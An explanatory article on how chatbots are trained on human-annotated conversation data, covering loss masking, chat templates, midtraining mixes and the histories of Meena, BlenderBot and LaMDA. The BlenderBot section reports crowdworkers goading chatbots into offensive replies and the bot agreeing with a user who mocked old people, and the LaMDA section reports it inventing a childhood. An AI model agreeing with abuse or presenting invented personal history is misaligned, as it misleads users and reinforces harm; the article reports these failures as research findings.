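# Human-Annotated Conversation Data in the Training of Chatbots

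## What is human-annotated conversation data, and how does it differ from web text?

Human-annotated conversation data consists of dialogues, or single requests with their responses, that people have written, rated or ranked to teach a language model to converse. Developers use it late in a chatbot's training, after the model has learned to continue almost any document plausibly from a far larger body of text, mostly from the web. The annotated conversations are used to train the model to apply that ability to answering users. The people who write and judge these conversations are called annotators, and those who find the work through an online platform for small paid tasks are called crowdworkers.

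### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the beginning of a text, the model estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, repeats this prediction over a corpus that often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the RLHF Book's lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

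The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*, puts the same quantity on a more readable scale. A loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

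Models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so their losses per token are hard to compare. Some developers therefore divide the total loss on a text by its length in bytes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used such a measure to choose the proportions of their training data in *Olmo 3*, the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or who is speaking. If a false sentence is common on the web, a model lowers its loss by predicting it.

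A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It may continue a request instead of answering it, which can surprise people who know only chatbots. The standard example comes from OpenAI's January 2022 blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the base model GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same sort, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like that on a web page probably belongs to a list of exercises. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made from GPT-3 with the help of annotators, began its answer to the same prompt by explaining that people went to the moon.

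A base model also does not reliably treat "you" in a question as possibly referring to a machine. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gave questions about inner life to saved versions of Pythia-410M, a small base model whose training text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. The continuations of "Are you conscious?" had human speakers, such as an interviewee answering a reporter or someone talking about meditation. Of 42,500 continuations across all the questions, 62 contained a first-person AI speaker, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidental.

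### Three kinds of annotation

Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, or with a chosen reward. Annotators supply material for it in three forms. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, with two responses to choose from. Response A gives the cause as Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere that ends "it's basically just physics". The table extends the example to all three forms.

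| Kind of annotation | What the annotator does | What enters the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a response, for example: "Air scatters blue sunlight more than red, so blue reaches the eye from all over the sky." | The request and this response, for the model to imitate |
| Attribute rating | Reads response B alone and labels it for one quality at a time | Sensible: yes. Specific: no. Unsafe: no |
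| Comparison | Reads A and B and picks the better | A is better than B |

A demonstration contains the most text and takes the most effort to produce. It shows one good response but not what would have been wrong with another. For ratings and comparisons, annotators only have to read responses. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, one main reason comparisons work so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one.

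Annotators giving attribute ratings assess each response on its own, so they can mark it as poor without comparing it to another. Google's LaMDA relied heavily on these ratings. A comparison only ranks responses against each other, so the preferred one may still be poor. If both responses to a mathematics problem are wrong, the annotator may choose the one with the smaller mistake, and the dataset will record it as preferred.

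In practice, these forms overlap. Many annotators mark how strongly they prefer one response on a scale, which has a tie in the middle if the number of steps is odd. Anthropic's early work used eight steps, which allowed no ties, but reduced every mark to "A" or "B" before training. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer collect a crude attribute rating from ordinary users. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a request with a lower-rated one, as was done with the UltraFeedback dataset.

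In longer conversations, the annotator usually compares responses only at the last turn. If the annotator chooses at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen response, so each choice also determines what the later choices are about.

A developer can use several forms of annotated data in sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 first on demonstrations and then with rankings of the model's outputs. Developers usually use comparisons and rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a single score. They then use those scores to train the chatbot.

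### How a conversation becomes training text

Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: *system* for background instructions, *user* for the person, and *assistant* for the model. Because a model that predicts tokens needs a single sequence of tokens, a small program called a chat template writes the list out as one text. It puts a marker and the name of the role before each message and another marker after it. These markers are special tokens that ordinary prose does not contain. They differ between model families, but the structure is much the same.

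When someone uses the finished chatbot, software applies the same template to the conversation so far and adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model then predicts one token at a time until it produces the closing marker. A base model also predicts the next token, but fine-tuning has made the chatbot likely to follow the opening marker with a helpful answer.

Šekrst measured the effect of the markers by giving the smallest of the finished OLMo 2 chat models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, the same prompts with and without the template. With the template, 33.8% of the continuations contained a first-person reference to being an AI, compared with 5.2% without it. The model's weights were identical in both conditions.

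Training on demonstrations uses the loss given above, with one change. Lambert's lecture describes it as prompt masking; loss masking is the more general name. The training program gives each token a switch *m*, set to 1 for tokens in the assistant's messages and 0 for everything else:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The user's words remain in the sequence, and the model's predictions depend on them, but training does not reward the model for predicting them. The model is therefore trained to respond to questions rather than ask them, which removes the pressure that led GPT-3 to answer a request with more requests. In a conversation of several turns, some developers train the model to predict only the last response, and others train it to predict every assistant message.

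For *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers formatted 200,000 conversations with a chat template, packed them into 31,402 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and computed the loss only on the assistant's responses. The sequences contain about 257 million tokens, including those masked out of the loss. The chat half of the set was synthetic, meaning that models wrote the dialogues, but the template and mask work the same way on dialogues written by human annotators.

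Masking also affects what is worth paying for. Because the model trains only on responses, it learns to imitate clumsy ones, but a clumsy question does little harm in itself.

### Web text and annotated conversation compared

The figures in the table come from Olmo 3 for web text and from Lambert's lecture for conversations.

| | Web text | Annotated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it, and for what purpose | People writing for other people, to inform, sell, argue or pass the time | Annotators, many of them paid, writing or judging in order to train a model |
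| How developers select it | Automatic filters, removal of duplicates and quality scores; 252.6 billion crawled documents shrank to 9.7 billion | They choose the requests, write instructions for annotators and discard poor batches |
| Scale | Trillions of tokens | About 10,000 human-written examples in good early recipes; around a million requests, mostly with model-written responses, in later ones |
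| What the training objective rewards | Predicting every token, whoever wrote it | For demonstrations, predicting the response; for ratings and comparisons, predicting the judgement, and then producing responses likely to be judged well |
| Whether it can mark a response as bad | No | Ratings and comparisons can; demonstrations cannot |

The last row needs a qualification, because people on the web often correct each other. A forum thread may contain a bad answer followed by a reply that explains what is wrong with it. Pretraining treats both as text to predict. The model may learn from such threads that bad answers attract corrections, which can be useful later, but the training objective does not penalize producing the bad answer. At this stage, the developer can only drop a document or use it less often. A comparison, by contrast, attaches a judgment to the response itself, in a form that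 a training program can use.

The two kinds of text also differ in their wording. Šekrst counted stock phrases in several corpora. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. It occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens in the conversations for fine-tuning OLMo 2, and about 4,900 times per billion in the comparison data for the same model. On the web, people write "I don't have time" three or four times as often as "I don't have access", but in the fine-tuning conversations "I don't have access" is about seven times as common.

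### Conversations inside the pretraining data

Until about 2022, developers generally pretrained chatbots on web text and fine-tuned them on conversations written by or for chatbots. That division no longer holds, for two reasons.

The first cause is that chatbots' output has reached the web. In Dolma, a later corpus that does contain chatbot transcripts, Šekrst found "as an AI language model" 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about 730 times in 2.6 trillion. The phrase is still almost ten thousand times rarer there than in the fine-tuning data. Newer crawls presumably contain more, but on this evidence accidental contamination is the smaller of the two causes.

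The larger one is deliberate. Developers now commonly end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected data, known as midtraining, and they include instructions and conversations in it. Olmo 3 is a good example because its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, published the whole mix. Its main stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from the web archive Common Crawl. They kept chats and question-answer pairs out of that stage because they thought there was too little such material to matter at that size, and that its outsized effect on test scores would make their experiments with other sources harder to interpret.

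The next stage, midtraining, used about 100 billion tokens. Web pages made up only 27.5% of these, instruction data 6.1%, worked-out reasoning by other models about 8.3%, and synthetic questions with answers 13.9%. Most of the rest was mathematics and code. The instruction data came to 6.1 billion tokens, roughly nine times what Šekrst estimates for the entire fine-tuning mix of OLMo 2. Of these, 5 billion came from Flan, a collection of older language-processing tasks recast as instructions, and 1.1 billion from Tülu 3, an earlier set of fine-tuning conversations.

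Ettinger and colleagues tested whether this helped by running midtraining on an intermediate version of the mix with and without the instruction and reasoning data, holding the total number of tokens constant. The resulting base model averaged 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without it, and scored higher with the data in every category of test. Because the experiment added both kinds of data together, it does not show how much of the gain came from the instructions.

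They left the chat template's special tokens, which are part of the fine-tuning format, out of the midtraining data. In a trial that included them, the base model began to emit the tokens in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0. This was mostly because the stray tokens broke the program that extracts the answers, not because the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The final mix separates messages with blank lines, and the model first encounters the special tokens in fine-tuning.

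Conversation data influenced even the selection of web pages for Olmo 3's main training stage. The developers scored pages for quality with a classifier whose examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with ChatGPT, and UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues. The best-scoring pages could appear in the training mix up to seven times. Text that resembles a chatbot conversation may therefore have made up a larger share of the training mix than of the web.

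Other developers start earlier or add more. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a first phase of about 23 trillion tokens, of which 1.97% (454 billion tokens) is general fine-tuning data and 1.52% is fine-tuning data for code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, also lists synthetic data in the style of fine-tuning examples among its pretraining sources. Developers do this because, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), studies have found that as little as 1% of instruction data at the middle stage considerably reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. Little of this added material comes straight from annotators. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, every instruction and reasoning source is labelled "synthetic", although people wrote some of the requests used to produce the data.

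Whether a model counts as a "base model" has become a matter of degree. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or only continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they call it a nearly pure base model.

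For the mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, whose developers did use question-answer pairs from chat models in pretraining, dropping the template also gave the best test results. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2 across five benchmarks with the bare question, and 23.8 with the usual method of showing four solved examples first. Liu and colleagues suspect that these models trained on questions and answers run together as continuous text, with no mask over the question. If they are right, experiments that use Qwen2.5 to measure what later training adds to a base model start from a model that has already had a good part of its fine-tuning.

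## How did earlier dialogue systems learn to converse?

The first conversational programs followed hand-written rules rather than learning from text. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the rules for ELIZA, which he described in 1966, and developers were still building chatbots this way fifty years later.

Retrieval systems reuse existing conversations instead. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues used a simple version as a baseline in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). It finds the stored message that shares the most words with the user's, giving rare words more weight, and returns the reply that followed it. The reply is usually fluent because a person wrote it, but it was written for a different conversation. Larger systems combine several such components under a dialogue manager, a program that tracks the conversation and decides what sort of reply comes next. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues note in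 *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) that the well-known chatbots Mitsuku, Cleverbot and XiaoIce all relied on complex frameworks of this kind. They built their own chatbot, Meena, as an attempt to do without such frameworks.

### Meena: prediction alone

Google trained Meena, a single neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, only to predict replies in public social media conversations. The developers treated each discussion as a tree, with the first message at the root and each reply branching off the message it answered. Each path down the tree was a conversation, and each message on it became a reply to predict, with up to seven earlier messages as context. The developers removed messages that contained web addresses, were repeated more than 100 times, came from accounts with "bot" in the name, or were flagged as offensive by a classifier, along with all the replies beneath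 them. This left 867 million pairs of context and reply, containing 40 billion words.

Meena's training loss covered only the reply, much like the masked loss that developers now use on demonstrations. But unlike demonstrations, the replies it trained on came from people talking to one another in public, and apart from the filters, nobody had picked them out as good answers. The best version reached a perplexity of 10.2 on conversations it had not trained on.

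To find out whether such a model could hold a conversation, Adiwardana and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether each reply made sense in context. A reply failed if it seemed confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong. If it made sense, the crowdworkers also judged whether it was specific. As a reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. The crowdworkers agreed more often on whether a reply made sense than on whether it was specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

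The second question is necessary because judging chatbots on sensibleness alone would partly reward evasion, as a trivial program called GenericBot shows. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Adiwardana and colleagues ran it on a fixed set of 1,477 short conversational openings, and crowdworkers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. GenericBot's two replies commit the speaker to almost nothing, so they can hardly be false or contradict an earlier turn. But none of its replies counted as specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so GenericBot's SSA was 35% and DialoGPT's was 51%.

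For the main results, people chatted with each system about whatever they liked for at least 14 turns, and crowdworkers rated its replies. Meena scored 72% as it came out of training. Conversations between company volunteers scored 86%, with replies that made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time. Mitsuku and Cleverbot both scored 56%, and XiaoIce scored 31%.

The scores for the older systems are rough. Volunteers used Mitsuku's free website, which did not run the version that had won competitions. They reached XiaoIce through shared accounts, which interfered with its profile of the user. XiaoIce's developers also aimed more at long-term engagement than at the two qualities in the score.

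The full version of Meena scored 79%, a gain of seven points without further training. For each reply, Meena's software samples 20 candidates and keeps the one the network considers most probable. Limiting each token to the 40 most likely choices and changing the randomness of the sampling raised the score to 74%. The other five points came from a rule that discards any candidate sharing a long run of words with an earlier turn. Before the rule was added, about a third of the conversations contained repetition. In one of them, Meena replied five times that it would love to go to Japan. The full version also had a classifier that removed potentially offensive candidates.

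Meena's developers therefore used human ratings to compare versions and choose settings, but they trained it only on social media text. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a model trained only to predict text could reach the human score if its perplexity were low enough, though they did not know whether the trend would continue.

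### BlenderBot: dialogues written for training

BlenderBot, which Facebook released in April 2020, added a second stage of training. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team pretrained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each with the thread leading up to it, and then fine-tuned it on dialogues that crowdworkers had written for training chatbots. The team built versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, and modelled the middle one roughly on Meena. They added the second stage because Reddit threads are group discussions, not conversations between two people, and remain noisy after filtering. Facebook also argued in its announcement that a model trained to mimic average public conversation will not necessarily learn the traits of the best conversationalists.

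The dialogues came from four datasets. One of them, ConvAI2, is based on Persona-Chat, which Zhang and colleagues had collected to give chatbots a consistent personality. Crowdworkers invented 1,155 characters and described each in at least five short sentences, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children". The researchers then paired crowdworkers, gave each a character at random and asked them to get to know each other. In an early trial, people had talked too much about their own character, so the researchers changed the instructions to ask for both questions and answers. The software rejected messages that copied the character description.

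In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 crowdworkers in the United States to create the Empathetic Dialogues dataset. One person picked an emotion from a short list, described a situation in which they had felt it, and then told a partner about it. In an example labelled "afraid", the speaker had been hearing strange noises around the house at night. The partner saw neither the label nor the description and responded only to what the speaker told them. The dataset covers 32 emotions, and the software steered people towards the ones they had chosen least. The 24,850 conversations usually have four or five turns, and BlenderBot learned the listener's part.

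Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) created *Wizard of Wikipedia* to move chatbots away from the generic remarks that a model can produce from memory. In each conversation, crowdworkers discussed one of about 1,250 topics, from e-books to toga parties, and could draw on passages from Wikipedia. The dataset records which Wikipedia sentence a reply used.

The last set, Blended Skill Talk, mixes personality, empathy and knowledge in the same conversation. One crowdworker in each pair could see suggestions from three bots, each trained on one of the older datasets, and could use, adapt or ignore them. In a conversation about video games, for instance, a bot suggested "I enjoy doing that after a hard day at work as well", and the crowdworker rewrote it to mention gaming. According to *Can You Put it All Together* (2020), which introduced the dataset, training on the three older sets together already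 worked, and fine-tuning on the blended conversations improved the models further.

All four sets consist of demonstrations. Together they contain about 460,000 utterances, or about one for every 3,300 Reddit comments in the pretraining data.

### What the fine-tuning changed

Roller and colleagues showed evaluators two whole conversations side by side and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. To test the effect of fine-tuning, they had each model talk to itself, which saved money. In about 140 comparisons, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model to the same model without fine-tuning by 61% to 39%. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, used conversations with people instead and got the same percentages.

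Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's conversations to Meena's published ones 75% of the time. They preferred the version without fine-tuning 53% of the time, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. They preferred a fine-tuned model with 90 million parameters, about a thirtieth of Meena's size, 61% of the time.

BlenderBot's performance came partly from the annotated dialogues and partly from a rule that kept the model from ending a reply before 20 tokens. Without this rule, the fine-tuned model's replies averaged 9.5 tokens, and it only tied with Meena. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the version with the rule by 83% to 17%, a wider margin than for fine-tuning. They seem to have taken short replies as a sign of dullness or lack of interest, a problem the rule fixed without any training.

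The results also suggest that perplexity alone is not enough to judge a chatbot. The 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity on held-out dialogue than the 2.7-billion-parameter model, but evaluators chose the smaller model in 56% of direct comparisons.

When evaluators compared BlenderBot's conversations with those of the Google volunteers, they chose BlenderBot 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues did not believe they had come close to human conversation. The test chats began with "Hi!", lasted about 14 turns and rarely got past introductions, which hid many faults. Across 100 chats, BlenderBot used the words "do you have" 110 times and people used them 6 times, but an evaluator who read one chat at a time would not notice. BlenderBot also tended to say it had whatever the user had just mentioned, such as a dog or a taste for the same bands.

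Fine-tuning made offensive replies less common. Both teams gave models prompts from Reddit and from ConvAI2 and counted the replies that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe. The table's figures for the smaller model come from Roller and colleagues, and those for the larger model come from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Source of prompts | Flagged before fine-tuning | Flagged after fine-tuning |
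|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters | Reddit | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| 90 million parameters | ConvAI2 | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | Reddit | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | ConvAI2 | 8.1% | 1.8% |

The likely reason is that models imitate the people whose replies they are trained on, and ConvAI2's crowdworkers were politer than Reddit users. In the tests of the smaller model, the classifier flagged 18.5% of the replies people had written on Reddit, but only 3.8% of those in ConvAI2, whose crowdworkers had been told to avoid toxic language.

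The improvement disappeared when users were hostile. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to goad chatbots into offensive replies, and built a test from 180 of these conversations. Human judges found 55.0% of the fine-tuned model's replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% for the model without fine-tuning, a difference of four replies. Xu and colleagues point out that a model trained only on polite conversation has no examples of how to answer abuse, and that BlenderBot's tendency to agree makes this worse. For example, BlenderBot agreed with a user who made fun of old people and called them gross.

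Records of the chatbots' own failures helped with this problem, which more demonstrations of pleasant conversation would probably not have solved. While goading the bots, the crowdworkers labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and older data on toxic language, and had the software change the subject whenever the classifier flagged a reply. Judges found 94.4% of the resulting replies acceptable.

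### Earlier and recent systems compared

By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Facebook's researchers had been paying people to write annotated dialogue for years, and had shown that a fairly small amount could change a pretrained model. Recent chat models differ from the systems of 2020 in ways other than their use of this data.

| | Meena and BlenderBot | Recent chat models |
|---|---|---|
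| Pretraining text | Social media conversations | Web pages of every kind, code, mathematics and more |
| Human judgements of the model's own replies | Developers used them to measure systems and choose settings | Developers also train on them |
| Typical use | Small talk | An assistant's tasks, such as explaining, editing and programming |
| Training after pretraining | None for Meena; imitation of crowdworkers for BlenderBot | Imitation, then optimisation against judgements by people or models |

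The first difference is more in the variety of the data than in the amount of computation. Meena's training made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, about 10 trillion in total, which is more than the 5.93 trillion in Olmo 3's main stage. But every pass used the same social media conversations, which contain little that could help a model debug a program or explain a contract, however well it learns to predict them.

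The second difference is less sharp than it appears in the table. BlenderBot's developers chose the 20-token minimum based on evaluators' preferences. In Blended Skill Talk, people also selected among replies that models had suggested, and the selected replies went into the training data. But neither process gave BlenderBot's training program rejected replies marked as worse. Xu and colleagues' classifier did learn from bad replies, but it worked as a filter and did not change the chatbot's weights. In 2022, Google and OpenAI used judgements of a model's own output to train the chatbots themselves, LaMDA and InstructGPT.

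The move from small talk to assistance changed what annotators have to write. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, explain that small talk is roughly symmetric, so a chatbot can learn by copying either speaker, including its own users. When people use the chatbot as an assistant, copying them fails because the chatbot would treat them as its assistant, which they do not want. Someone therefore has to write the assistant's side or judge the model's attempts at it. The assistant also has to describe itself differently. BlenderBot learned from people playing invented characters with jobs, pets and children, whereas the conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 are full of the phrase "As an AI language model".

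Imitation also only raises the probability of what a person wrote. Roller and colleagues tried to address this with unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for phrases that the model uses more often than people do. It cut the uses of "do you have" from 110 to 60, but evaluators showed no significant preference between talking to chatbots trained with and without it. A program set the penalty by counting phrases, and nobody had judged whether each reply was good.

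Shuster and colleagues report a more direct comparison using BlenderBot 2, an intermediate version that can search the internet. Crowdworkers considered 33.2% of its replies good. This rose to 42.0% after training on their corrections to its search queries, choice of facts and replies, and to 47.0% with a method that also learned from their ratings of replies as good or bad. The first release of BlenderBot 3 used the corrections but not yet the ratings. It started from a model that Meta had pretrained on a much wider range of text than Reddit, and its fine-tuning data still included Persona-Chat, Empathetic Dialogues, Wizard of Wikipedia and Blended Skill Talk.

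## What did crowdworkers' ratings add to Google's LaMDA?

Google used crowdworkers' ratings of replies to train LaMDA, its successor to Meena, as well as to test it. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of training a chatbot on ratings of particular qualities in its replies, including the annotators' instructions and ages. Google trained the model on these ratings to predict how crowdworkers would rate a reply. It then used the predictions to choose among candidate replies during a conversation and to select better dialogue for further training.

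### The base model

Meena had learned from social media conversations alone. For LaMDA, Google gathered 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many, and only half came from conversations on public forums. English Wikipedia, programming sites and a cleaned collection of web pages called C4 supplied 12.5% each. The remaining 12.5% came from other web pages, half of them not in English. Thoppilan and colleagues chose this mix to make the model good at dialogue but still able to do other tasks, such as writing code.

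The largest version of LaMDA has 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google also trained versions with 2 billion and 8 billion, which lets readers compare the effects of size and annotation. Before fine-tuning, each version chose its replies much as Meena did. It sampled 16 candidates and kept the one with the best score for probability and length.

### What people rated

Google collected three sets of annotated conversations, one for each thing it wanted to improve.

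| | Quality | Safety | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with LaMDA | 6,400 | 8,000 | 4,000, plus 1,000 for checking the model's searches and rewrites |
| What people talked about | Anything | Anything, sensitive topics, or whatever might provoke an unsafe reply | Questions of fact |
| What annotators did with each reply | Rated it as sensible, specific and interesting | Rated it against a list of safety objectives | Looked up its claims and corrected it |
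| Voting rule | At least 3 of 5 annotators say yes | At least 2 of 3 see no violation, for every objective | None given for the corrections |

Google took two criteria, sensibleness and specificity, from Meena's evaluation and added a third, interestingness, because a better model could satisfy the first two and still be useless. For example, a chatbot asked how to throw a ball might answer that you pick it up and then throw it, which makes sense and is specific to the question. Google asked annotators to mark a reply as interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty.

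The quality labels tend to be strict. A "maybe" did not count as a yes, and annotators were instructed to choose the negative label when in doubt. The questions also formed a sequence, so a reply that an annotator did not find sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting, even if it was funny.

Thoppilan and colleagues give the size of the quality set as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, without explaining the difference. The larger figure probably includes both speakers' messages, and the smaller one only LaMDA's replies. The set has 6,400 conversations, which were required to be 14 to 30 turns long. A total of 121,000 turns would average about 19 per conversation, within that range, while 61,000 would average fewer than 10.

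For safety, Google wrote a list of things LaMDA should never do. The first category covers harm, including violent content, medical claims, financial advice and the promotion of gambling or alcohol. The second covers slurs, stereotypes and other unfair treatment of groups. The third covers misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, such as support for a political party.

Participants knew that the chatbot they were talking to had no safety filter. In the adversarial conversations, they tried at every exchange to provoke an unsafe reply. They stopped after five exchanges if they had succeeded, and otherwise continued for up to ten. Other annotators then labelled 48,348 of LaMDA's replies across the three types of conversation and judged 41,810 (86%) safe. Of the rest, they labelled 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, with some replies in more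 than one category.

Under the safety vote, a reply can count as safe even if all three annotators object to it. If one finds it harmful, another biased and the third false, each objective still has two votes of "no violation".

### One model that generates and judges

Google turned the ratings into text so that LaMDA could learn them by predicting tokens, as it did in the rest of its training. If a user asked "What's up?" and the reply was "not much", the training example contained both messages, followed by the name of an attribute and a number. The three examples in the paper end in "SENSIBLE 1", "INTERESTING 0" and "UNSAFE 0". Google masked the other tokens so that only the number counted toward the loss.

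After this training, the probability that LaMDA assigns to "1" after the word "SENSIBLE" is its estimate of how likely crowdworkers are to find the reply sensible. The same model therefore generates replies and acts as a discriminator, which predicts their attribute ratings. LaMDA has already processed the conversation and the reply by the time it makes these predictions, so each one requires processing only a few more tokens. Facebook's safety classifier for BlenderBot was a separate model that had to process the conversation separately.

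Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, describe what happens when a user sends a message. The model generates several candidate replies and predicts the ratings of each. The software discards candidates with low safety scores and ranks the others by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The user sees only the winning response. In this example with invented numbers, the safety threshold is 0.80 and a user says they have just started keeping bees.

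| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.98 |
| "A hive can hold fifty thousand bees by midsummer. How many hives do you have?" | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 4.07 |
| "Bees are the reason I moved to the moon." | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| "A few stings a week will cure your arthritis, so skip the gloves." | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Discarded |

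The reply about arthritis would have won with a score of 4.35, but the filter removes replies with low safety scores before the rest are ranked by quality, so the reply about the size of a hive wins instead.

"That's nice" ranks above the joke about the moon only because sensibleness has triple weight. With equal weights, the joke would score 1.45 and "That's nice" would score 1.08. The only reason Thoppilan and colleagues give for the triple weight is that it worked well across their measures.

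### From ratings to new training text

The discriminators also changed which replies LaMDA was likely to generate. Thoppilan and colleagues took 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, had LaMDA score them for safety and quality, and kept the best 800,000. They then fine-tuned the model to produce those replies in context.

Annotators rated tens of thousands of LaMDA's replies, and the model applied what it learned from those ratings to millions of messages that no annotator needed to read. But the replies that LaMDA learned to imitate still came from ordinary people talking on the internet, whereas BlenderBot had imitated crowdworkers writing for a chatbot.

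Some of the fine-tuned model's answers reflect this. When a user asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, LaMDA said it had insulted a girl's hair in first grade, and it apologised to her by name. The reply is polite, specific and rather touching, but the childhood is invented, and Google's safety objectives have no rule against a chatbot claiming to have had one.

### Learning to look up claims

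Ratings can lower a false statement's score but cannot correct it, so Google tried to improve groundedness by having crowdworkers show LaMDA how to check its claims. Some talked with LaMDA, and others read earlier conversations turn by turn. They left a reply unchanged if it made no claim about the world, if its claim was common sense, or if it concerned only the character LaMDA was playing, such as a remark about having baked three cakes last week.

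For any other claim, the crowdworker typed queries into a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator) through the same text interface LaMDA would later use. The crowdworker then rewrote the reply using the results, adding a link if they came from the open web. This produced 40,000 turns of demonstrations. Another 9,000 turns were labeled for whether the model's own queries and rewrites were correct.

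LaMDA learned from these examples to draft a reply, write a query, and then either revise the draft or search again. The first word it generates determines whether the text goes to the tools or to the user. If the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the model changes the age to 35.

A longer example in the paper begins with a question about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft said that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active until the late 1960s, before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched for the two names, found nothing to support the claim, and repeated the search to get the next result. It then replaced the claim with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and added a link.

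Looking things up did not make LaMDA reliable. In another conversation, it found a source on Yuri Gagarin's flight and told the user twice that Gagarin had not landed on the moon. A little later, it said he had brought back moon rocks.

### What improved

Thoppilan and colleagues tested quality on the 1,477 conversational openings from Meena's evaluation, safety on 1,458 turns held out from the adversarial conversations, and groundedness on 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of replies that crowdworkers judged to meet each criterion. Groundedness counts only replies that make claims about the world, and is the percentage of those that a known source supports.

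| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 2 billion parameters | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| Base model, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| 137 billion, after quality and safety training | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| Full LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |
| Full LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |

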